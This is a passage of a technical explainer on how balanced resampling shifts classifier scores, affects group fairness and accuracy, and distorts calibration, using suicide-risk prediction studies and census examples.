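The same reasoning applies beyond logistic regression. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, studied the most accurate classifier that keeps a fairness gap below a chosen limit. For common fairness measures, including demographic parity and equal sensitivity, that classifier applies a separate threshold to each group. They proved that the best unconstrained classifier on suitably resampled data makes the same decisions, as long as the resampling changes only the sizes of the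 cells. Their algorithm picks a set of cell sizes, trains a model, measures the gap and adjusts the sizes, repeating until the gap reaches the limit. A developer can therefore stop short of full balance.

### What the derivation assumes

The formula for the shift holds only with random sampling within each cell. Preferential sampling instead removes or copies borderline cases, which changes the likelihood ratios as well as the base rates, so patients in the same group no longer get the same shift.

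The model must also be able to learn the odds in the resampled data. Ionescu and colleagues state that their version of the formula holds in large samples for an unpenalised logistic regression that has the right form and includes group as a predictor. If the model is too simple, its coefficients are a compromise between groups, and changing the weights shifts that compromise. A penalty on large coefficients also interferes because it pulls the group coefficients toward zero even without resampling.

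Balancing closes the gap entirely only if the other columns have the same distribution in every group in the balanced data. Having the same distribution in the original data is not enough. Ionescu and colleagues generated their other columns independently of group, but their weights only about halved the gap in the share of people predicted positive, from 4.1 percentage points to 2.1 when group A had the higher base rate. In that simulation, a member of group A had a logit 0.7 higher than a member of group B with the same other values. But the base rates were 13.5% and 10%, and their logits differ by only 0.34. The weights could remove only that 0.34, which left about half of the difference.

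The base rates were closer than the individual odds because the other columns predicted the outcome very well. Most people were almost certain to be negative or positive whatever their group, so the extra 0.7 changed few outcomes. Members of group B also needed stronger risk factors in the other columns to become positive. The two groups therefore differed in those columns among people with the same outcome, even though they were alike in the population as a whole. The condition that matters is the naive Bayes assumption that the other columns are independent of group among people with the same outcome. Drawing within cells preserves this independence, but it can make the other columns depend on group in the data as a whole.

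Bhat and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether balancing brings odds ratios to 1. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, so 1 means no difference. They generated 50,000 rows with a group and 20 other features, drew 800 rows from each cell, and repeated this 100 times. With three groups, they set the group coefficients to −0.5, 0.2 and 1.0. The table shows how far the odds ratios were from 1 on average, first calculated from the groups' raw base rates and then from the fitted model, which compares people with the same other features.

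| Other features (three groups) | Before, raw base rates | Before, same other features | After balancing, same other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.005 |
| Continuous, uncorrelated | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.011 |
| Continuous, correlated | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.134 |

Balancing removed nearly all of the difference in the first two rows, but left about a sixth of it when features were correlated. With ten groups, the average distance fell from 0.37 to 0.005 or 0.010, but only to 0.073 with correlated features. Changing each group's intercept without retraining did about as well as balancing in every case.

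In the third row, the other features are correlated with one another but not with group. The spread of risk is a more likely cause than the accidental correlation with group that Bhat and colleagues conjectured. Their method of generating correlated features also made each feature's variance about 20 times as large, so risk varied far more from person to person. Even before balancing, the raw odds ratios were closer to 1 than the like-for-like ones (0.84 against 0.62), as in the simulation by Ionescu and colleagues. Balancing the cells removes the raw difference but leaves the part of the like-for-like difference that did not appear in the base rates.

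### When group is not an input

The suicide models had race as an input, but Ionescu and colleagues note that clinicians dispute the use of race in clinical models and that developers often remove it. A model without it cannot give each group its own shift. It can only respond to the columns it has, and a patient's odds are then multiplied by:

(average s1 among positives who look like this patient) ÷ (average s0 among negatives who look like this patient)

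The averages are taken over the groups those similar people belong to. If group can be predicted from the other columns, such as postcode or language, the multiplier is close to that of the patient's own group. If the other columns carry no information about group among patients with the same outcome, everyone in the hospital's cell-balanced sample gets the same multiplier, 3.8, and the groups do not move relative to each other. Most real data is somewhere in between. Zeng and colleagues also warn that a model trained on data in which group is independent of everything else can still produce unequal results if the people it is later used on differ by group.

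Balancing can be unfair to individuals when the model has to infer group from other features. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied methods that use group in training but not in prediction. They tested a constraint on the training objective, not resampling, but any method that hides group from the finished model has to rely on proxies. In their invented hiring data, past employers had chosen people only by work experience, and women had less experience and longer hair on average. The constrained model brought hiring rates nearly level by rewarding long hair. Several short-haired women with more than twelve years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule, while some long-haired men with less experience gained them.

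The same thing happened, more mildly, with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Lipton and colleagues changed a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections, to imitate past discrimination, and then applied the constraint. The other columns predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Even so, five of the 43 students in the test data whom the constrained model newly rejected were women whose other characteristics resembled the men's. Separate thresholds would have kept the order of applicants within each gender.

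Later theory explains why the results are so hard to predict. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the best fair rule adjusts each person's decision threshold according to the probability that someone with their features belongs to each group. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) compares the best fair rules with and without group as an input. When group is an input, the rule never lowers the rate that the fairness measure tracks, such as sensitivity, for the disadvantaged group, and never raises it for the advantaged group. When group is not an input, the effect depends on the data. People who belong to one group but resemble the other, called "masked" candidates, get the wrong group's correction. If all the changed decisions are rejections of people who look like the advantaged group, the rate can fall in both groups, and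 the gap narrows because the advantaged group's rate falls more.

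## What did balanced resampling do to suicide-risk predictions in California?

In April 2021, Yates Coley and colleagues reported that two suicide-prediction models worked much better for some racial groups than for others. According to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021), they trained a logistic regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits to predict suicide within 90 days. The 5% of visits that one model rated riskiest accounted for nearly half of the suicides among White patients, but only about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

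Coley's team suggested several causes for the gap: these patients have less access to mental health care, clinicians diagnose them less often when they do get it, and officials may record some of their suicides as accidents. Resampling only repeats existing records, so it cannot add missing diagnoses or correct death certificates. But part of the gap might come from training data made up mostly of White patients, and the Californian researchers tested that possibility.

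### Three training sets

*Resampling to address inequities in predictive modeling of suicide deaths* (Reeves, Bhat and Goldman-Mellor, 2022) is the three researchers' fullest experiment and reworks their 2021 study. The data covers 35.4 million emergency department visits, for any complaint, by 12.8 million Californians from 2009 to 2012. A visit is positive if the patient died by suicide in California by the end of 2013. Only 37,661 visits (under 0.11%), by 9,364 patients, were positive.

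| | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 17,337,370 | 9,863,670 | 4,437,649 | 2,014,810 |
| Suicide records | 27,974 | 4,739 | 2,099 | 1,246 |
| Suicide records per 100,000 | 161 | 48 | 47 | 62 |

Reeves and colleagues shuffled the data by patient and put about 60% into training, 20% into validation and 20% into testing, so that no patient appeared in more than one part. They then resampled the training part in three ways.

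The Blind set contains the suicide records and an equal number of negatives chosen at random, regardless of race. At the rates in the table, about 60% of the White records in this set would be positive, compared with 31% of the Hispanic and Black records and 37% of the Asian ones. A model trained on it can therefore learn to treat being White as a strong predictor of suicide.

The Separate design does the same within each group and trains one model per group. The Equity set contains 7,500 rows drawn with replacement from each of the eight cells, or 60,000 in all. The smallest cell, Asian patients who died by suicide, has roughly 750 training rows, so each appears about ten times. The cell for White patients who died by suicide has nearly 17,000 rows, and 7,500 draws would miss almost two thirds of them.

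The researchers trained four kinds of model on each design: logistic regression, naive Bayes, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting earlier errors. They repeated the resampling and training with ten random seeds and averaged the results. For each model, they set the decision threshold to give a specificity of about 76% on the training set.

### Results by group

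The table shows the logistic regression's results on the test records.

| | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, Blind | 76% | 32% | 30% | 43% |
| Sensitivity, Separate | 58% | 63% | 56% | 69% |
| Sensitivity, Equity | 61% | 63% | 52% | 58% |
| Specificity, Blind | 57% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Specificity, Separate | 75% | 74% | 66% | 66% |
| Specificity, Equity | 71% | 76% | 78% | 79% |
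| AUC, Blind | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| AUC, Separate | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| AUC, Equity | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

With Blind training, the model identified 76% of the White suicide records, 32% of the Hispanic ones, and less than a third of the Black ones. It also wrongly flagged 43% of the White patients' negative records. Equity training raised sensitivity to 63% for Hispanic records and lowered it to 61% for White records. The false-positive rate fell for White patients and rose for all other groups.

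The gap in sensitivity between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 47 percentage points to 14. (The gap in the table is slightly narrower, probably because Reeves and colleagues measured it in each of the ten runs and then averaged.) The gap fell from 37 points to 12 for naive Bayes and from 58 to 13 for the random forest. XGBoost's gap shrank least proportionally, from 56 to 24, and the model still identified only 50% of Black suicide records, against 70% of White ones. Gaps in specificity also narrowed for all four models, from 30–45 points to 8–17.

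The last three rows of the table give the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A model that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and raising or lowering all of a group's scores by the same amount doesn't change that group's AUC. That is why the AUC didn't reveal the problem here. The Blind model had an AUC of 0.73 for both White and Black patients, but it caught 76% of suicide records in one group and 30% in the other.

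Equity training changed no group's AUC by more than 0.02 in any of the four models, so the models ranked patients within each group about as well as before. However, each group's scores moved relative to the threshold, as expected from the shift in log-odds.

Separate models for each group narrowed the gap about as much, but AUC for Black patients fell from 0.72 or 0.73 to between 0.66 and 0.69, probably because a model trained only on Black patients had roughly 1,250 suicide records to learn from. Separate logistic regressions caught 56% of Black patients' suicide records and wrongly flagged 34% of their negative ones, while the Equity model caught 52% and wrongly flagged 22%. Reeves and colleagues suggest equity-directed resampling when groups are too small for their own models.

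### The effect on everyone together

Reeves and colleagues did not report results for the whole population, but their tables contain enough data to calculate them. The calculation below covers the 33.7 million records of the four groups in the models, and assumes that the test set had the same mix as the full data. It weights each group's sensitivity by its number of suicide records, and its specificity by its number of other records. White patients account for 78% of the suicide records and 51% of the others.

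| Calculated for all four groups | Sensitivity: Blind | Separate | Equity | Specificity: Blind | Separate | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 66% | 59% | 61% | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| Naive Bayes | 63% | 57% | 59% | 75% | 74% | 73% |
| XGBoost | 70% | 58% | 68% | 74% | 76% | 70% |
| Random forest | 67% | 59% | 70% | 73% | 71% | 64% |

For logistic regression, switching from the Blind model to the Equity model lowered sensitivity by about six points before rounding and specificity by less than one. If the models had scored all 33.7 million records, the Equity model would have caught about 2,100 more suicide records among Hispanic, Black and Asian patients and missed about 4,200 more among White patients. False alarms would have fallen by about 2.4 million for White patients and risen by about 2.7 million for the other three groups. Rounding in the published rates could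 account for much of the small drop in specificity, but the drop in sensitivity is clearer.

With the random forest, by contrast, sensitivity rose by three percentage points and specificity fell by ten. That would mean identifying about 1,000 more suicide records but also raising 3.3 million more false alarms.

Even the better models are imprecise because suicide is rare. About one in 930 of these records belongs to a patient who died by suicide. Among the records the logistic regression flagged, the figure would be about one in 360 with Blind training and one in 400 with Equity training. Reeves and colleagues accepted many false alarms because they had a light intervention in mind, such as a phone call, and considered a missed death much worse than an unnecessary call.

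### Why accuracy and thresholds mislead here

Because the outcome is so rare, overall accuracy nearly equals specificity. Measured that way, Equity training lowered the logistic regression's accuracy by less than one point and the random forest's by about ten. But accuracy here mostly reflects how few patients the hospital decides to call, and a model that flagged nobody would be over 20 points more accurate than any of the twelve trained models. Reeves and colleagues left accuracy out of their results because of the class imbalance.

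The thresholds also complicate the comparison between designs, because some of the small loss comes from how the researchers set them. In the Blind training set, the negatives are a random sample of all negatives, so a specificity of 76% there should carry over to the population, and it nearly did (75%). In the Equity set, White patients make up a quarter of the negatives instead of half. The logistic regression's specificity, averaged equally over the four groups, was exactly 76%, but it was lower in the population because White patients, the group with the most false alarms, count for more there.

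The problem is more serious for the random forest, whose specificity on the test records averaged about 66% across the four groups, ten points below the target. The forest had probably fitted its training rows so closely that a threshold chosen on them was too loose for new patients. A looser threshold raises sensitivity, so the forest's three-point gain in sensitivity does not show that balancing improved the model. With balancing, its AUC was the same or slightly lower in every group. A fairer test would choose each threshold on untouched validation data with the natural mix of patients, so that every model flagged the same number of people.

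### Why the 2021 figures look better

The 2021 study by Bhat and colleagues reports a larger effect. With logistic regression, resampling narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest group sensitivities from 43 percentage points to 2, leaving all four groups between 77% and 79%. For the White group, sensitivity fell from 91% to 79% and specificity rose from 31% to 51%.

The earlier version used 44.9 million records and a much larger training set than the 2022 version. It set thresholds at a training specificity of 56%, which makes every model flag more people. It also split the data by visit instead of by patient, and it reported no repeated runs. Neither paper isolates the effect of each change, but splitting by visit can inflate test results, so the 2022 figures are a safer guide to how the models would perform on new patients.

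The effect on the whole population was similar. By the same calculation, the 2021 logistic regression's sensitivity fell from 83% to 79% and its specificity from 56% to 54%. Bhat and colleagues noticed the loss for White patients and conjectured that equalized odds might require some such decline.

### Limits of the Californian data

Reeves and colleagues again left out Native American patients, who had only 264 suicide records. A separate study, *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, used a sample of 16,835 patients, 85% of them American Indian, of whom 324 had attempted suicide. One existing model came from a validation sample that reported no American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

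Coroners may also misrecord suicides more often in some groups, so a model with equal sensitivity on recorded suicides could still have unequal sensitivity on actual ones. Hospital staff may record a patient's race incorrectly, though Reeves and colleagues assumed that this was rare enough not to matter much. They caution that patients can belong to several vulnerable groups at once, for example through disability or poverty, and that a model trained on one state in one period may not work elsewhere.

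Another limit is that sensitivity is measured across visits rather than people. A sensitivity of 61% means the model flagged 61% of suicide records, and a person with many visits is counted many times.

### Newer work on suicide-risk models

Balancing can also make models overstate risk. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models. Developers had corrected for class imbalance in 41 of them, and only one of those was then recalibrated to the real frequency of the outcome. The others would tend to overstate risk, often strongly. In the Californian case, a model trained on a cell-balanced sample would give a typical patient a score of around 50%, when the real risk is around 0.1%. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not reveal this error. It matters little if staff use the scores only to decide whom to call, but a great deal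 if a clinician reads them as probabilities.

In a Maryland study, *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions on different mixes of suicides and controls and tested them all on the natural mix, at a fixed threshold of 0.5. On hospital discharge records, the model trained on equal numbers of suicides and controls caught 79% of suicides, but only 1.4% of its flags were correct. The model trained on the natural mix caught 14%, and 71% of its flags were correct. The AUC barely differed (0.90 and 0.91). Much of the difference in flagging comes from keeping the threshold fixed while the scores shifted. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures precision across all thresholds, was also lower with balanced training (0.05 versus 0.25). Discarding most of the controls made the model worse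 at picking out the patients at the very highest risk. Reeves and colleagues discarded nearly all of their negatives in every design and did not report precision.

Whether a model needs rebalancing by race seems to depend on the data. In *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning in suicide risk*, the same Maryland team (Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues, 2025) trained five kinds of model without resampling and found little difference by race for most of them. For XGBoost, sensitivity differed by less than nine points between White patients and everyone else. This is limited reassurance, because the comparison combined all other groups and race was missing for 69% of the living patients in the insurance data. The gaps by clinical history were much larger, up to 56 points between patients with and without a psychiatric diagnosis. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting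 Suicide Risks*, a study of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids, also found comparable error rates for Black and White patients.

Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, found larger racial gaps in 755,322 visits to a Massachusetts health system. They gave extra weight to the rare outcome but did not balance by race. Sensitivity was lower for Black patients than for White patients, and in some tests it was zero. But the primary care test data contained only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, and the mental health data contained twelve. With one case, a model's sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%, so these results are weak evidence of how large the gap is.

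The US Department of Veterans Affairs instead changed the inputs to its suicide-prevention algorithm, REACH VET, after The Markup (2024) reported that it favoured White men. The 2025 update removed race and ethnicity and added military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Reeves and colleagues kept race as an input and balanced the data so that race carried little weight. Removing race is simpler, but other variables can still stand in for it.

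## Why can overall accuracy fall?

A model trained on data that resembles the deployment population should do well on that population. Resampling deliberately removes that resemblance. The developer fits the model to an artificial population, in which every cell might be the same size, and then uses it on the real one.

This mismatch can lower accuracy even with unlimited data and exact risk estimates. Resampling can also lower accuracy by leaving fewer distinct people to learn from or by inflating the scores. If the model is too simple to treat two groups differently, resampling can also lower accuracy by making the model fit the small group better and the large group worse. Developers can avoid only some of these losses.

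### Training on one population and predicting for another

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and a model that estimates every patient's risk of returning exactly.

| True risk of returning | Patients in group A | Patients in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 10 |

The hospital flags everyone with a risk above 0.5. It does not flag patients at 0.2, and 80% of them do not come back, so the model's predictions are correct for 80% of them. They are correct for 60% of the patients at 0.4 and at 0.6, and for 80% of those at 0.8. That makes 560 correct predictions in group A and 142 in group B, or 70.2% overall.

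The developer then trains on a cell-balanced sample. Group A's base rate is already 50%, so its scores don't change. Group B's is 35%, so balancing multiplies its predicted odds by 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or 1.86, as the shift formula predicts. Patients in group B with a true risk of 40% now score 55%, which is above the threshold. Those with a true risk of 20% score 32%, which is still below it.

| | Original data | Cell-balanced sample |
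|---|---|---|
| Flagged, A and B | 50%, 20% | 50%, 50% |
| Sensitivity, A and B | 70%, 37% | 70%, 71% |
| Specificity, A and B | 70%, 89% | 70%, 62% |
| Accuracy, A and B | 70%, 71% | 70%, 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 70.2% | 69.0% |

Only sixty decisions changed, all for patients in group B, the group that balancing was meant to help. Of those patients, 24 will come back and 36 will not. Leaving them alone was right 36 times and flagging them is right 24 times, so the hospital loses 12 correct predictions in 1,000. The 24 get a useful call they would have missed, and the 36 get a call they did not need. Overall accuracy falls, but a hospital that considers a missed return much worse than an unnecessary call would still find the change worthwhile.

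Each model is more accurate on the population it was trained for. If all four cells were the same size, the balanced model would be 68.2% accurate and the original model 66.6%.

Flagging a patient with risk *p* is correct with probability *p*, and not flagging them is correct with probability 1 − *p*. If the risk estimates are exact, the most accurate rule is therefore to flag everyone whose risk is above 0.5. Classifying a patient differently from this rule lowers the expected number of correct predictions by |1 − 2*p*|. Resampling can raise accuracy only if something in the original setup was wrong, such as the model's estimates, the threshold or the labels.

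The choice of sample also matters. Here an independence sample would lead to the same decisions as the cell-balanced one, while equal group sizes would change nothing. Medical researchers face the same mismatch between sample and population when they recruit a fixed number of people from each stratum. *Correcting Classifiers for Sample Selection Bias in Two-Phase Case-Control Studies* compares ways to correct a classifier that learns from four equally large strata and then predicts for a population where the strata differ in size.

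### The price of a smaller gap

Kamiran and Calders worked out the smallest loss of accuracy needed to narrow the demographic parity gap by a given amount. They began with a perfect classifier, whose predictions match every label, so its gap equals the difference in base rates between the groups. Narrowing that gap requires making mistakes, and the problem is to find the fewest mistakes that narrow it by the chosen amount.

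Only two kinds of mistake help. The classifier can predict a positive outcome for a negative member of the disadvantaged group, or a negative outcome for a positive member of the advantaged group. Either mistake costs the same accuracy, one prediction out of the total. But it changes a group's share of positives by one divided by the size of that group, so a mistake in the smaller group closes more of the gap. The cheapest plan puts them all there:

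accuracy lost = (smaller group's share of the population) × (reduction in the gap)

This plan changes how many people receive a positive prediction. If the number of jobs or loans is fixed, the classifier has to make the two kinds of mistake in pairs. With M pairs it loses 2M correct predictions, and the gap shrinks by M divided by the size of one group plus M divided by the size of the other. Combining the two gives:

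accuracy lost = 2 × (one group's share) × (other group's share) × (reduction in the gap)

Their sample of US census records has 16,192 women and 32,650 men, and the share of high earners is 19.45 percentage points higher among the men. If the number of positive predictions is fixed, full parity lowers accuracy by 2 × 0.33 × 0.67 × 19.45, or about 8.6 points. That is about 2,100 women wrongly predicted to be high earners and as many men wrongly predicted not to be. If the number of positive predictions can change, the loss is about 6.4 points.

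Changing predictions to make a classifier fairer reduces accuracy less if the classifier is imperfect, because some of the changed predictions were already wrong. Suppose a developer changes some of an 86% accurate classifier's predictions at random, choosing only by group and predicted outcome. Then 86% of the changed predictions become wrong and 14% become right, so the net loss is 72% of what it would be for a perfect classifier. In general, by Kamiran and Calders's second theorem, the loss is the perfect classifier's loss times (2 × accuracy − 1).

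Their best-known result involved an even smaller loss of accuracy. A decision tree trained on the original census data had an accuracy of 86.05% and a gap of 16.48 points. After preferential sampling, its accuracy was 84.3% and its gap 3.32 points. By the second theorem, random changes that narrowed the gap this much would have lowered accuracy by about 4.2 points with a fixed share of positives, or 3.1 without that condition, compared with the tree's loss of 1.75. Always predicting a low income would be 76.3% accurate, so the tree lost a little under a fifth of its advantage over that rule.

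Changing predictions for borderline cases reduces accuracy less than changing them at random. In the thousand-person example, bringing group B's flagged share up to 50% takes sixty new flags. Choosing them at random from the group's 160 unflagged patients would lose 27 correct predictions on average, because most of those patients have a risk of only 0.2. Flagging the sixty patients at 0.4 would lose only 12 on average. Preferential sampling copies and drops the rows closest to the boundary, so the retrained model's predictions should change mainly for people like those in these rows. Ordinary resampling within cells has a similar effect, because a constant shift in the logit changes predictions only for the people nearest the threshold.

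Accuracy falls faster as the gap closes. Kamiran and Calders expected the first reductions to cause almost no loss of accuracy, since the least certain predictions change first and later reductions change more certain ones. On the census data, they compared these score-based changes with random ones, using three kinds of classifier with a separate cut-off for each sex, and the score-based changes reduced accuracy considerably less. They also found that their methods narrowed the gap more with classifiers that are sensitive to small changes in the data, such as decision trees.

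### A lower limit on the errors

A related result puts a limit on every method that achieves demographic parity, including resampling. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under exact parity the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates:

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |base rate of A − base rate of B|

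If 31% of a group is positive and a classifier predicts that 20% is positive, it must be wrong about at least 11% of the group, whichever members it picks. Under parity, both groups have the same predicted share, so each group's error rate is at least the distance between that share and the group's own base rate. These two distances add up to at least the difference between the base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half that difference or more. If the classifier leaves a gap between the groups' predicted shares, the lower limit on the sum of the two error rates falls by the size of that gap.

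The limit applies to the sum of the two groups' error rates, regardless of group size, so overall accuracy can stay fairly high if the smaller group has most of the errors. In Zhao and Gordon's version of the census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women are high earners, so the limit is 19.7 points. If all the errors at that limit were for women, who are a third of the sample, the overall error rate would be about 6.4%, the same as Kamiran and Calders's minimum accuracy loss.

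Zhao and Gordon then trained neural networks on this data without resampling it. They added a second network, trained to predict a person's sex from the first network's internal features, and penalised the first network when the predictions were correct. The table shows the results, in percentages and percentage points, as they strengthened the penalty.

| Penalty | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Difference between the groups' errors | Demographic parity gap |
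|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

Reducing the gap from 18.9 points to 3.2 added 0.9 points to the overall error. Reducing it by another 0.4 points added 3.5 more. If a developer insists on exact parity, most of the increase in error may come from closing the last small part of the gap.

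The theorem explains little of this. Even without a penalty, the two groups' errors added up to 27.5 points, well above the theorem's minimum of 19.7, so the network could in principle have reached parity without making more mistakes. The minimum does not show how much accuracy an ordinary classifier must lose, and it applies only to demographic parity, since a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates.

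### Fewer distinct people to learn from

So far the worked example has used exact risk estimates. Real estimates come from a limited number of rows, and resampling reduces the information in those rows. Undersampling discards rows, while oversampling repeats some without adding new ones.

Survey statisticians measure the cost of unequal weights with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

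The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of rows if every row has the same weight, and is smaller otherwise. If all rows vary equally, their weighted average is as uncertain as a plain average of that many rows. For Kamiran and Calders's ten job applicants, the weights add up to 10 and their squares to 12.1, so the effective size is 100 ÷ 12.1, or 8.3. Removing the link between sex and success therefore reduces the effective size by nearly two applicants.

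The cost depends heavily on the target. For the hospital's training data, with cells of 190, 760, 20 and 30 rows, the figures are:

| Training set | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Original data | 1,000 |
| Independence sample, as weights | 992 |
| Equal group sizes, as weights | 190 |
| Cell-balanced sample, as weights | 178 |
| Cell-balanced sample, as 1,000 random draws | about 150 |

The independence sample loses little information because it changes few weights by much. A cell-balanced sample gives half of the total weight to the fifty people in group B, so whatever the model learns from both groups together depends largely on those fifty. Drawing more rows would bring the last figure closer to 178 but not past it. Group A also loses information. Taken alone, its 950 rows carry about as much information as 608 equally weighted rows, because each returning patient now has four times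 the weight of each of the others.

A similar calculation, using the record counts published by Reeves and colleagues, gives an effective size of about 18,000 for the suicide models' 60,000-row Equity training set. Their Blind set had about 43,000 rows, all different. Equity training barely changed the AUC for any group, so an effective size of 18,000 was apparently enough. The formula is exact only for averages, so for a classifier, a small effective size is only a warning that accuracy may fall.

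The losses are larger when the outcome is very rare or the dataset is small. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which undersampling often lowered the AUC of logistic regressions, and the losses also grew with the number of predictors. In the hardest case, where 1% of 2,500 people were positive, undersampling left about 25 positives and 25 negatives from which to estimate 24 coefficients, and the fitting algorithm did not converge without a penalty on large coefficients.

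Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested three ways of balancing outcomes on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Undersampling did the most harm to a model of cardiovascular death, lowering its AUC from 0.73 to 0.65. That dataset had 5,636 people, fewer than 200 of whom had died. The only clear gain in AUC, from 0.88 to 0.91, came from undersampling a dataset large enough to lose many rows, with 3.7 million blood-glucose readings, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

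In the Maryland suicide study, predictive performance fell as more controls were discarded. Kitchen and colleagues trained models on hospital records with one, two, five or ten controls per suicide, and then with all the controls, about 436 per suicide. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.05 with one control per suicide, then rose to 0.06, 0.11 and 0.15, and reached 0.25 with all the controls.

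Oversampling keeps the common rows but can make the model overfit to the copied ones. In the hospital's cell-balanced sample, each of group B's twenty returning patients appears about twelve times. A developer might forbid a decision tree from making any rule that covers fewer than ten rows, to keep it from fitting individual patients. Twelve copies of one patient meet that minimum, so the tree can make a rule for that patient alone and give a high score to anyone who matches it. Tuning the model's settings on held-back rows of the resampled data makes this worse, because copies of the same patient land in both the training and held-back rows, so the most flexible settings look best.

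This overfitting makes predictions too extreme. Statisticians detect it with the calibration slope, the number they would have to multiply a model's logits by to match real outcomes. A slope below 1 means that high scores are too high and low scores too low. In Andersen and colleagues' test on undiagnosed diabetes, one automated system that trains and combines many models had a slope of 0.98 on the original data, 0.62 after repeating the rare rows, and 0.17 after SMOTE. Its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.82 and 0.73, respectively. XGBoost, trained on the same data, kept its AUC at 0.82 or 0.83 throughout, so the damage depends on the learning algorithm. The problem is most severe in neural networks that can fit every training row.

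### Inflated scores

Accuracy also falls when a developer interprets the scores without accounting for the resampling. In a calibrated model, a score of 0.5 means that the patient is as likely to return as not, so 0.5 is the most accurate threshold. After balancing, a score of 0.5 means even odds in the artificial population rather than among real patients.

The measured distortion is close to what the shift formula predicts. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues trained models to tell malignant from benign tumours in 3,369 premenopausal women, of whom 20% had a malignancy. They measured the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to a model's logits to make its average prediction match the observed rate of malignancy. It was close to zero without resampling and between −1.32 and −1.50 after undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. The shift formula predicts −1.44 from the training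 data's base rate of 19.2%.

The AUC was 0.79 or 0.80 for every version of the model. With a threshold of 0.5, the model without resampling correctly identified 31% of the malignant tumours and 96% of the benign ones. The resampled models correctly identified 69% to 75% of the malignant tumours and 74% to 78% of the benign ones. Those rates imply that overall accuracy fell from about 82% to between 73% and 77%, below the 79% that a model would get by calling every tumour benign. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues got much the same sensitivity and specificity from the original model by lowering its threshold to 0.192. Accuracy therefore fell because the resampled models caught more cancers but misclassified many more benign tumours, a trade-off that can also be made without resampling.

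Accuracy can fall sharply when the outcome is very rare. The published rates for the Maryland hospital records imply that the model trained on equal numbers of suicides and controls was about 87% accurate at a threshold of 0.5, while the model trained on the natural mix was 99.8% accurate.

Inflated scores do the most harm when someone has chosen the threshold to reflect a particular trade-off. A doctor who would treat anyone with a risk above 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Net benefit, a measure of clinical usefulness, includes this trade-off. It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives multiplied by *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), where *t* is the threshold, all divided by the number of patients. In the tumour study, the resampled models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 or more, which is worse than treating nobody. In the imaginary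 hospital, staff who kept a threshold of 0.3 after cell-balancing would be calling patients with a true risk as low as 10% in group A and 22% in group B.

Newer studies have extended the finding from logistic regression to other models. Andersen and colleagues found that all three balancing methods worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, by 0.03 to 0.08 for the typical model. None consistently improved the AUC. Intharah and colleagues call calibration the strongest independent evidence against resampling. They cite C. Yang and colleagues, who built 1,566 models on four health databases and found the same overestimated risks. Intharah and colleagues also audited 71 studies of resampling methods, and none reported any measure of calibration.

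Weights distort the scores in the same way. Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe a suicide model by Sanderson and co-authors that gave each death 124 times the weight of each survivor. If the model learns those weighted odds, a person with a true risk of 1 in 125 gets a score of 50%.

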